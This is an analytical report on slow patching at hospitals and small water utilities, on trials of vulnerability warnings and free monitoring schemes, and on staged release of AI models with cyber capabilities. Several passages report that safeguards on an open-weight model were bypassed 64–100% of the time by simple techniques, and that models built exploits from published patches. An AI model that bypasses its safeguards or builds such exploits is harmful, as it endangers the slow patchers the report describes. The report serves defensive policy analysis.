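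That is one outage out of several, so it cannot show how often patches break things, but it does show that a patch can cause an outage even at an agency with some of the world's best technical staff. An operator with no test system has less protection. Suppose one patch in 50 breaks something. A bank that installs 200 a year would get four faulty ones, and if testing caught three, it would have one outage. A hospital that installs 80 a year without testing would have between one and two. If it sped up to install all 200, it would have four.

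Organisations that patch slowly gain one benefit from waiting: faster organisations discover the faulty updates first. A water system that installs an ordinary update two weeks late may receive a corrected version and avoid stopping its pumps. But if attackers are already using the flaw that the update fixes, waiting two weeks could be dangerous.

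## Experiments and pilots that warn, scan or help small organisations

A warning about a flaw makes some operators patch sooner, but small organisations often never read it. Warnings have the strongest evidence because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. Schemes that scan, train or monitor small organisations mostly report participation, with no comparison group, and the AI pilots of 2026 have published even less. No trial, scheme or pilot has yet shown that the hospital's 90 days or the water system's 105 days can be cut to the bank's 15.

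### Randomised trials of warnings

In an early test of warnings, researchers scanned the internet on 24 April 2014, more than two weeks after the Heartbleed flaw became public, and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They split 4,648 network contacts at random into two groups and on 28 April emailed one group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to repair instructions. Eight days later, 39.5% of the warned contacts had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the others, so the warning led about one contact in eight to start patching sooner. The other group received the same email on 7 May and soon caught up. Both groups levelled off at about 57%.

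The recipients ran whole networks, so most probably had technical staff. All 17 who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed. They usually said that somebody else controlled the machines that were still vulnerable, or that their own scans had missed them. The researchers also left out devices with built-in software, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines, because the owners probably had no way to patch them. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a warning would help a village with an old controller.

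A trial in January 2016 was more relevant to small organisations. It covered 43,865 WordPress sites with known flaws and 925 sites with flaws in their own code, which no standard update could repair. Researchers randomly divided the sites into five groups. They warned four of the groups, each through a different kind of contact, and sent two reminders. The table shows the share of sites that were no longer vulnerable about a month later.

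| Who received the warning | WordPress sites | Sites with flaws in their own code |
|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses, such as webmaster@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The site's registered owner | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The network provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| National response teams and other go-betweens | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

On average, warnings raised the share of repaired WordPress sites by 2.5 percentage points. They had a larger effect on sites with flaws in their own code, which were rarely repaired without a warning. But these were among the most popular sites on the web, so they are more likely than a 40-person charity to have a developer.

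Most of the warnings never reached anyone who could act on them. Recipients opened only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports. Many emails bounced or went to spam folders, and some sites had no registered address. About 40% of the opened reports led to a repair. Better delivery would help, though perhaps less than the 40% figure suggests, because people who open such reports are probably more careful than those who ignore them. Warnings can also backfire. One hosting company threatened to sue the researchers' university, and others told customers to fix their sites quickly or have them taken offline.

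In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested ways of warning network operators about security problems, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet, the equipment most like the village's pumps. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best, but most recipients still did nothing. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why. They also tried phone calls and social media, but neither was clearly better than email.

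AI scanning will find many more flaws to warn people about. *Make notifications great again* points out that warnings can go to the wrong person, or the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand them, and that these problems multiply with the number of warnings. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that it was still hard to find reliable contacts for everyone affected. AI could help to find the right person and explain the flaw in plain language. But criminals can also use it to write equally convincing fake warnings, so a part-time operator has good reason to delete real and fake warnings alike.

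In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger measure: an internet provider restricted the connections of customers with vulnerable systems until they fixed the problem. These customers fixed it more often than those who only got an email. Restricting connections may be reasonable for a home or a small office, but cutting off a hospital could do as much harm as disconnection did during WannaCry.

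### CISA's free scans and ransomware warnings

CISA runs a free service that regularly scans the internet-facing machines of American organisations that sign up and emails them a list of flaws. It has said that participants typically cut their exposure by 40% within a year. But organisations that sign up already have somebody who wants the list, and some would have improved without it. A utility like those in Nather's $2,000 example would still have to fix the flaws, though it would not have to pay for a scanner.

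CISA's ransomware warning pilot looks for machines with flaws that ransomware gangs use and contacts the owners, who do not need to have signed up. CISA has legal power to make internet providers identify some of these owners, which deals with one of the problems in the email trials. It reported that it sent 1,754 warnings in 2023 and that in 852 cases (49%) the owner patched the machine, protected it in another way or took it offline.

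The pilot had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 852 would have acted anyway. More than a quarter of the unwarned Heartbleed group started patching within eight days. The 49% figure also covers organisations of every size, and small ones may have acted less often. The pilot probably did some good, because a call from a government agency is harder to ignore than an email from a stranger, but its effect was almost certainly smaller than 49%.

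### Wiz's AI scans of hospitals and public services

AI can also look for weaknesses that no published fix would remove. In September 2026 Wiz, a Google subsidiary, launched a free service that uses an AI agent to probe the public websites and applications of hospitals, charities and infrastructure operators. Luttwak and Nagli (2026), in *Scan for Good*, describe what it had already found:

- At a public hospital, anyone online could take control of the channel that sends alerts to staff phones.
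- A private hospital's appointment-booking site let strangers take over a server and exposed patients' details.
- A municipality was exposing health and financial information about roughly 5,000 elderly residents.
- A rail operator had leaked a database that gave control of its routes, schedules and service announcements.

The AI found all of these by itself. Wiz's researchers then confirmed that each was real, told the organisation privately and worked with it on the repair.

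Most of these weaknesses seem to come from how one organisation set up its own systems. They are safer to report than flaws in shared software, because when a hospital corrects the permissions on its own server, attackers learn nothing they can use against another hospital. Reporting them causes almost none of the harm that Rescorla attributes to attacks following public disclosure, so finding one helps even an organisation that is very slow to fix it, provided it eventually does.

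Luttwak and Nagli report that organisations have fixed "hundreds" of exposures. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many exposures the AI found and how many organisations it scanned. The published cases are also the ones in which repair went well. Two of the organisations in those cases, a rail operator and a national archive, may have been short of security staff without being below the cyber poverty line.

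Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* that Wiz has invited all infrastructure operators to apply. The county hospital's only technician would have to hear of the offer, get permission for the scan and deal with the results. If Wiz keeps helping with repairs, it will supply some of the labour that warning emails don't provide. But that help comes from Wiz's researchers, whose time is much scarcer than the AI's.

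### OpenAI's pilot with state and local governments

The Center for Internet Security (2026), an American nonprofit, announced a pilot with OpenAI on 3 September. State and local governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, confirm they are real, decide which matter most and get help fixing them. This is closer to what the water system needs than a scan alone would be.

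There are no results yet. The two organisations promise guidance, lessons learned and recommendations, but their announcement does not mention a comparison group. They could copy the Heartbleed trial at little cost by giving half of the participants the tools a few months after the other half. If they only compare participants before and after they get the tools, they could attribute to the AI changes that were caused by a month with many Microsoft patches or by a scare like PHP2Shell.

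### Help for rural water utilities

DEF CON Franklin sends volunteers to small utilities. The DEF CON hacker conference started it in 2024 with the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 27 volunteers have helped 21 utilities in seven states. They have changed default passwords, turned on multi-factor authentication, mapped networks and written plans for responding to attacks. In Wilder, Idaho, a town of about 1,500 people, a volunteer suggested improvements and the superintendent of public works, Chelsie Johnson, carried them out. She now teaches what she learned to her counterparts in neighbouring towns.

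The volunteers were still working with six of the 21 utilities. Most visits were meant to end once they had solved a particular problem, so the other 15 were not all failures. But some utilities dropped out because they had to deal with lead pipes or chemical pollution first. There seemed to be enough volunteers, since Franklin's founder, Jake Braun, says people are asking for more assignments.

Franklin also examined security companies' free offers to water utilities and found most of them useless to the utilities. Some required an expensive device, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret.

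A second project had similar trouble. *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes how the Cyber Readiness Institute phoned more than 1,000 utilities to offer a free course on passwords, software updates, phishing and file storage. The calls brought in only a handful. The Institute had hoped to enrol up to 200 utilities, but 72 began the course and 43 finished. About a third of participants served more than 10,000 people, so many were not small. When asked what might stop them acting on the training, respondents most often named a lack of security staff (26 answers) or money (24).

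The Institute credits its personal coaches with a much higher completion rate, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports that 76.7% of the utilities with a coach finished. That would be 46 of the 60 coached utilities, but only 43 utilities finished in total. The 76.7% is probably the share of finishers that had a coach, 33 out of 43. If so, only 33 of the 60 utilities with a coach finished, compared with 10 of the 12 without. The pilot is therefore no evidence that coaching works. It doesn't show that coaching fails either, because utilities that turned down a coach may have been more confident to begin with.

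Recruiting through trade associations looks more promising. More than half of the utilities that joined through an association finished the course, compared with a third of the others. This may be because keener utilities are more active in their associations, but it also fits Franklin's experience that operators distrust free help unless somebody they know vouches for it.

In August 2026 Franklin and the rural water association moved from occasional visits to continuous monitoring. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Franklin pays five security companies, including Rapid7, to watch the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. If a company's software detects an attack or a flaw, the company alerts the utility, which can fix the problem or ask a volunteer for help. The companies pass what they learn to a new Water Watch Center, which plans to share it with the rest of the industry.

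Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System* puts the share of utilities eligible for the free monitoring service at 91% of about 50,000, or roughly 45,500. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, describes the service as operating in 26 states. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) reports that nearly 100 utilities had made contact by late November, and only the first of them were being monitored. If all of them join, the service will cover about one eligible utility in 450. At the same pace, reaching the rest would take more than a century.

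If utilities join faster, funding will limit the service, because the project relies on grants and connecting each utility has been one of the most expensive steps. At a hypothetical $5,000 per utility, monitoring all 45,500 would cost about $228 million a year. Braun says the federal government will eventually have to pay.

Monitoring shortens the time an intruder goes unnoticed, which matters to a utility that takes 105 days to patch, but it speeds up patching only if somebody acts on the alerts. Braun describes a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. He says Franklin could send it alerts all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it". The volunteers are supposed to act on the alerts, but it is not yet clear whether enough of them can do so at short notice.

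Rural hospitals have comparable offers. In 2024 Microsoft announced free security assessments for American rural hospitals and discounts of up to 75% on security products for the smallest ones. A discount helps a hospital that already has someone to run the product, but for the others it may mean another product to maintain without the staff to do it.

### Updates that need no operator

In the WordPress trial, 1,134 of the 8,773 sites in the unwarned group still moved to a newer version of WordPress within the month. Warnings added only about 220 repaired sites per group. Ordinary updating, whether by owners, hosting companies or the software itself, therefore repaired about five times as many sites as the warnings did. Making updates automatic for more sites would probably achieve more than improving the emails.

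A supplier's fix can protect sites whose owners do nothing. Nine of the sites with flaws in their own code used the same faulty component from an outside company. That company fixed it on 8 February 2016, and all nine became safe the same day. Researchers working by email would have had to persuade nine separate owners. Reclaim's shared-hosting customers benefited in the same way during the PHP2Shell emergency.

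The evidence for automatic updates and hosted services is less rigorous than the evidence for warnings, because nobody randomly assigned organisations to use them. A charity that pays for good hosting may also be better run in other ways. This problem matters less than it does for training or coaching, because updates and hosting protect organisations more directly. Neither updates nor hosting does much for the water system's pump controllers.

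### Disconnection and manual control

The water system could instead disconnect what it cannot patch. Suppose attackers start using the flaw in its remote-access program on day 5. If the operator disconnects the program on day 3 and reconnects it after patching on day 105, attackers on the internet never get a chance to use the flaw. But for those 102 days, somebody has to drive to the pumping station to check the pumps. A utility with one part-time operator might manage that for a week, or decide it never needed the remote connection.

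People who can run a plant by hand can limit the harm if an attacker gets in. When hackers made the water system overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, officials stopped the flow manually, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *first water utilities take volunteer cyber help*. Manual control doesn't reduce exposure, so a measure of the gap based on exposed days would not reflect it. But it may determine whether an attack leaves a village with an overflowing tank or with no water. Ellis suggests that facilities rehearse manual operation with a "day without the Internet".

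The Fragile Foundations Sprint, a 100-day project by the Institute for Security and Technology, focuses mainly on these measures. About 100 people joined its opening call. One group is assessing unusual defences, and others cover which failures would do most harm, suppliers, plain advice for operators, and policy. The project also asks operators for interviews of an hour or more, which should help it avoid recommending things they cannot do.

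The project's findings are due on 9 December 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Launch Event Registration* (2026). They will be recommendations, which cannot by themselves show that operators are safer. The Cyber Readiness Institute found that many utilities already struggle to navigate scattered official guidance, and the new recommendations will help only if someone has time to follow them.

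### Can AI agents do the patching?

The most hopeful proposal is that AI agents could do the work that no employee has time for. So far the evidence comes from other tasks, such as writing patches for suppliers or, in the case of Wiz's agent, finding weaknesses that people then repair. The task closest to an operator's own work is deciding what to fix first. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AI agent changed the rating of 75% of 9,967 high-severity findings in cloud systems after checking their context. About half of its verdicts used evidence from outside the system that the scanner had flagged.

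Sorting of that quality could matter more to the hospital than faster installation. If an agent could safely set aside 75% of the 200 fixes that arrive each year, 50 would remain, fewer than the 80 the hospital can install. But only one or two of the 200 fix flaws that attackers use. An agent that wrongly set aside one of those would leave the hospital worse off than a slow technician who eventually installed it. The share of ratings that the agent changed does not show how often it was right. Cloud systems also have far better records than a county hospital's systems do.

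To install patches, an agent also needs an administrator's password for each machine and a way in from outside, both of which are useful to attackers. A company whose agents looked after 500 water systems would be a more attractive target than any single system. In 2021 criminals spread ransomware to between 800 and 1,500 businesses through Kaseya's software, which IT providers use to manage their customers' computers. An agent could work only during agreed hours, through a connection that the operator switches on, but then the operator has to be there.

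Testing becomes easier when one provider serves many similar customers. Microsoft's November 2026 update fixed 1,252 flaws, and Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) notes that security teams had to weigh the danger of each flaw against the chance that its fix would disrupt other software, which no village can do. A provider with 100 similar customers could install an update at five of them, wait two days, and continue only if nothing broke. The other 95 would have the fix on about day 3, before attackers who need five days could strike, and a faulty update would stop five systems instead of 100. If attackers strike on the day the fix is released, those 95 customers would be exposed for two or three days, which is still far less than 105 days.

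This would work best for office computers and websites, many of which can already update themselves. It is riskiest for pumps and patient monitors, where help is scarcest. Two villages may have wired the same model of controller to different pumps, so a successful update in one is weak evidence that it will work in the other. Someone would also have to be on site to open a valve by hand if the restart fails, because an agent can't.

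Somebody must also be responsible if the update goes wrong. A provider may refuse to pay for a day without water or, to cover that risk, charge more than a small utility can afford. The manufacturer may withdraw its support if anyone else changes the software. Franklin's volunteer in Wilder avoided part of the problem by advising Johnson, who made the changes herself.

An agent could likewise prepare each update and ask the operator to approve it. In the earlier example, each fix took the hospital's staff six hours, or 480 hours a year for 80 fixes. If approval took ten minutes, all 200 fixes would take about 33 hours, which a part-time operator might be able to find. But an operator can check the agent's work in ten minutes only if they understand the proposed change. Otherwise, they would be taking responsibility for a decision the agent had in effect made.

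## What the evidence implies for staged release of AI cyber capabilities

Staged release means giving a capable AI model first to chosen defenders and only later to everyone. The evidence favours starting with suppliers, because operators below the cyber poverty line can install the suppliers' fixes without using the model themselves. But attackers gain similar capabilities within months, often before slow operators have installed those fixes, and AI companies have put far more money into giving defenders access to models than into helping operators install fixes.

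### From Glasswing to general release

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. The others, such as Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, mostly supply or protect software that other people run. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview. Afterwards, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

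OpenAI relied more on verification. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) proposed giving defenders broad access to advanced capabilities, with more access for those who had earned more trust. By June, OpenAI had three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks.

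Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries and worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, including power, water and healthcare. Many were suppliers. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

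In the same announcement, Anthropic said that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a version that blocks hacking requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had let only a handful of organisations use such a model. Few maintainers had fixed the flaws Anthropic had reported by the time Fable 5 was released, so the timing seems to have depended on the safeguards rather than the fixes.

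OpenAI released its next model even faster. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed GPT-6 Astra for several weeks to strengthen its protections, then planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers. OpenAI gave some approved organisations access to the model on 3 September and was due to release it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. So the public can now use very strong models, and staged release mainly determines whose security requests they refuse.

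### Who has access now

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners to the highest. The table combines Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with the current rules of OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Checking and ranking flaws, responding to attacks, analysing malware |
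| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Companies only | Advanced testing, the newest models with fewer refusals, and some specialised cyber models |

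A village water system can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. The utility needs a paid plan, its registration details and multi-factor authentication. From 15 December it will also need phishing-resistant authentication. These rules make it harder for criminals to steal a defender's account, but they would also exclude utilities with the shared logins that EPA inspectors found.

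OpenAI is stricter with its newest models. In September, it said that Daybreak Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced security work after the first testers. Blue users now get fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 models require Red itself.

A small operator probably loses little by waiting for access under a staged release. It rarely has source code to scan, and an ordinary model can already explain an advisory or help plan an update. Whether its IT provider and equipment makers have access matters more.

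An IT provider can apply to Anthropic to use Claude on its customers' behalf, as long as its staff review the results before handing them over. The provider needs one approval for itself and another for the service. OpenAI does not let approved organisations extend Daybreak to third-party customers and directs them to a separate partner programme. A two-person firm that looks after 30 clinics therefore has a clearer route with Anthropic.

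Small operators may also benefit through products they already have. In August, Anthropic said that security companies would build Mythos 5 into their tools. Customers would receive alerts or suggested patches but could not ask the model to write an attack. This seems a sensible way to widen access, though it reaches only operators who can afford the products.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the June group included any makers of pump controllers, because Anthropic did not name the water, healthcare and hardware organisations in it. An estimate of 100 million people affected would also favour the largest suppliers, because a controller used in 5,000 villages of 600 people serves only three million, even if none of those villages could cope with an attack.

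### How long the head start lasts

The defenders' head start ends when attackers have a model that can do much the same work. That model will most likely be open-weight, which means anybody can download it and run it privately. Its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of only four months for general ability in May, so open-weight models seem to be further behind on cyber than on most tasks.

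The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar lag with older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure came from short tests of particular skills, and the higher one from a simulated attack on a company network, which tests whether a model can carry out a long plan. AISI considers the simulation evidence weaker because it has fewer simulations than short tests, and the simulations include no defenders. An attacker may also need little money, since one long attempt in AISI's tests cost about $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the older closed models.

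Z.ai also ran a brief staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would withhold GLM-5.3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for two weeks while it tested its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic still require for their strongest hacking capabilities.

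Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their tests for Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. The software developer jyn notes that Anthropic sells a competing product but agrees with the warning.

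Epoch AI's estimate suggests a slightly later date. It puts GLM-5.3, released in August, six to seven months behind the frontier, or about level with the leading models of January or February. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so with the same lag, an open-weight model would have been expected to match it in October or November. But a model that scores below Mythos Preview overall can still build a working attack by itself, which is enough to endanger anyone who patches slowly.

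If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. The first partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before that announcement. The power, water and healthcare organisations added on 2 June would have had at most 87 days of access before the weights came out.

### A worked example with 180 days

Suppose defenders have a head start of 180 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and checking and reporting a flaw takes 30 days. Fixing it takes another 14 days, the average Anthropic gives. A typical operator then takes 43 days to finish installing the fix, the median in Verizon's data.

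A flaw found on day 0 is closed on day 87, with three months to spare. One found on day 120 is closed on day 207, 27 days too late. The table repeats the calculation for the operators in the earlier examples.

| Operator | Days to install | Flaw found on day 0: closed on | Flaw found on day 120: closed on | Latest discovery closed by day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted service | 0 | Day 44 | Day 164 | Day 136 |
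| Bank | 15 | Day 59 | Day 179 | Day 121 |
| Typical operator | 43 | Day 87 | Day 207 | Day 93 |
| Hospital | 90 | Day 134 | Day 254 | Day 46 |
| Water system | 105 | Day 149 | Day 269 | Day 31 |

The bank closes the flaw found on day 120 with one day to spare. The water system closes flaws in time only if they are found in the first month. Early discoveries therefore help slow patchers far more than later ones do, which is a reason to include the suppliers of their equipment in the first group of partners rather than the second. The organisations that joined in June had 87 days, just long enough for a typical operator to close a flaw found on the first day.

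Whether an operator that updates twice a year closes a flaw in time depends on when its updates fall. If they fall on days 40 and 222, the operator misses the fix for the flaw found on day 0 by four days, because that fix comes out on day 44. It then closes the flaw on day 222, 42 days after the deadline. It closes the flaw found on day 120 on the same day. If the updates fell on days 170 and 352 instead, it would close both in time. Averaged over all possible update dates, the operator closes the first flaw on day 135 and the second on day 255. Its chance of meeting the deadline is about 75% for the first and 9% for the second.

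These figures are probably optimistic, because most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported still have no fix. PHP's developers took 71 days from the first AI-assisted reports to a release. If fixes took 71 days instead of 14, the typical operator would patch in time only for flaws found by day 36. The example also leaves out any backlog of fixes.

### Fixes that help attackers catch up

Attackers could act before day 180, because a published fix may let a weaker model exploit a flaw it could not have found on its own.

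*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test on Firefox. Mozilla publishes changes to the browser's code before the finished update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those changes to build attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Just loading a malicious page could have exposed a user's files and the cookies that keep them logged in to other sites. Even a bank that installs every update immediately is vulnerable between the publication of the code changes and the arrival of the update.

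Anthropic had similar results with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Without access to the source code, the model also turned 8 of 21 Windows patches into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With their safeguards turned off, Anthropic's public models could also build such exploits, though fewer. More than half the patches in each group did not yield a working attack, so an operator that is slow to install a fix will not always be harmed by the delay.

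In the worked example, attackers can study the fix from day 44. If they can use it at once, the bank is exposed for 15 days and the water system for 105, however long the head start lasts. The head start does protect both during the 44 days before the fix, when attackers with an equal model might otherwise have found the flaw. If they had found it on day 0, the bank would have been exposed for 59 days and the water system for 149. Compared with that case, staged release shortens each exposure by 44 days. The difference between the two stays at 90 days, but the water system's exposure goes from about 2.5 times the bank's to 7 times.

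Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This delay still helps against attackers who need the report, but GLM-5.3 needed only the changed code.

### Who should get access first

The case for suppliers is that one supplier can protect thousands of operators, including charities that have never heard of the model, as Mozilla did with its 271 Firefox fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That may be true of browsers and hosted services, but it is doubtful for pump controllers, whose fixes pass through more intermediaries, and it does not apply to equipment whose maker has closed.

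Critics of selective access object that it lets AI companies choose the winners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in the security business, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI partly shares the concern. SecurityBrief reports that the company thinks deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate. Yet one of OpenAI's criteria is whether the applicant can strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which a security firm can show much more easily than a county hospital.

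The small number of approved organisations also supports the objection. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, while OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations by September. A bank that scans its own payment system gains protection that no water system shares. But criminals might steal any extra account, and few of the excluded hospitals have their own software to scan. Opening the schemes to more IT providers, hosting companies and small equipment makers would help such a hospital more than giving its only technician an account.

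Some people doubt that the secrecy was worthwhile. Schneier denied in June that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting it mainly kept a useful tool from defenders. Garrity judged in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that better models were more likely to help defenders than attackers, and complained that Anthropic had left more than 150 findings unpublished after their deadlines. The small rise in exploited flaws seems to support early release.

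AISI's results count against Schneier's view, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. The exploitation record is also weaker evidence than it looks. It covers January to June, and Fable 5 came out only three weeks before the end of that period, so the calm may be partly due to the restriction. But GPT-5.5 was already on sale by then, with safeguards.

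A general release with safeguards addresses much of the complaint about secrecy. People can use the model to review code, repair known flaws and sort alerts, while the company can still block attacks and ban accounts. The safeguards are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, and other filters should stop some of the rest. OpenAI also warned that, at launch, the safeguards would interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted. Even so, this kind of release seems much safer than publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse.

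A longer restriction would help slow patchers. If it lasted 360 days instead of 180, the water system could patch flaws found up to day 211, instead of day 31, before the restriction ended. This would not help against attackers who work from published fixes. Nor can one company, or even one country, maintain the head start alone. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes how the US government limited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens in June, after which Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later.

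Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, was premature in concluding that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren's argument was much stronger by the end of August. A longer restriction would now need the agreement of open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, and the most Z.ai has accepted is two weeks.

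On balance, the evidence supports giving suppliers a short period of early access, then releasing the model generally with safeguards. It offers less support for holding a model back for many months, unless the delay leads to many more fixes being installed.

### Waiting for fixes to be installed

An AI company could widen access at each stage only once operators had installed fixes on a set share of affected machines, such as 80%. That would reward quick patching and address a weakness in the releases so far, which companies based on confidence in their safeguards.

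Verizon's survival curve shows that the percentage would be hard to choose. At the latest pace, reaching an 80% threshold would take a little over three months, and reaching 90% would take most of a year. By then an open-weight model would probably have caught up, and the rule would be keeping defenders from using tools that attackers already had.

An overall percentage could also look good while small utilities remained unprotected, because most of the machines in scanner records belong to richer organisations. Internet scans that reported small utilities and hospitals separately would help, although they would miss equipment behind a firewall. Governments would have to pay for most of this measurement, and AI companies would bear the cost of delayed sales. The measurement would be more useful for identifying which operators need help than as a strict condition for releasing a model.

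### Pacing and bundling disclosures

Maintainers have good reason to ask Anthropic to report more slowly, because spreading reports out would let them work through their queues. It would also help the hospital that faces 200 fixes a year do the same. But everybody who runs the software would be at risk for longer, because somebody else may find the same flaw before it is fixed. Three teams reported the PHP fault within two weeks, so serious flaws in popular programs are poor candidates for delay. Delay makes more sense for low-severity flaws in software that few people study.

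Suppliers can reduce the work without much delay by putting many fixes into one scheduled update. They should also shorten the time between publishing changed code and shipping the finished update, since that interval was exploited in the Firefox experiment. Both measures mainly require engineering time from suppliers. Volunteer projects would need outside money to adopt them.

AI companies can also send fewer bare reports and more tested patches. Patch the Planet, a project of OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, combines models with expert review. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings, 661 patches and 458 accepted patches across 65 open-source projects. That is about seven accepted patches per project, compared with fewer than one fixed flaw per project from Anthropic's reports. The comparison overstates OpenAI's advantage if its partners chose projects with active maintainers,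 but it suggests that paying experts to turn findings into tested patches gets more flaws fixed than sending a longer list of flaws. OpenAI says it has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security.

### Places for hospital and water suppliers

Reserved places would correct the bias towards suppliers with 100 million users. Anthropic could instead rank suppliers by how many of their customers cannot protect themselves. The maker of a controller used in 5,000 villages would then rank above the makers of many consumer apps.

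The long wait for Heartbleed fixes on industrial controllers supports this idea, as do the flaws that Forescout found in components shared by many device makers. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's delay left both the bank and the hospital exposed for 60 more days. Early access could remove much of that delay if the manufacturer had engineers free to use it.

The AI company would pay for the model's use, at fairly low cost to itself. The manufacturer would still have to pay for testing and safety approval, and it has little reason to do so for equipment it no longer sells. AI companies could therefore attach conditions to access, such as requiring manufacturers to provide security fixes for older equipment and offer them to customers without a support contract. This would give small customers some of the influence over suppliers that Nather thought they lacked. Hospitals and utilities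 that buy jointly could write the same terms into their contracts.

### Paying for installation

OpenAI has made the largest offer to poor operators. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training and technical support for groups that include water utilities, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The company says that participants at its second meeting for utilities together serve more than half of the US population. They could still represent only a small share of American water systems, because a small minority of those systems supply most customers.

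The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that OpenAI's $1bn commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that registering interest guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. A utility could use credits to understand its flaws, and the training may help it act on them, but it can't pay a technician with credits.

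Paying technicians might be cheap. Suppose one costs $100,000 a year, including travel, and visits each of 50 small water systems four times a year. The roughly 40,000 American systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer would need 800 technicians, who would cost $80 million a year, or 8% of OpenAI's commitment. That is $2,000 a year per system, the same sum as in Nather's example.

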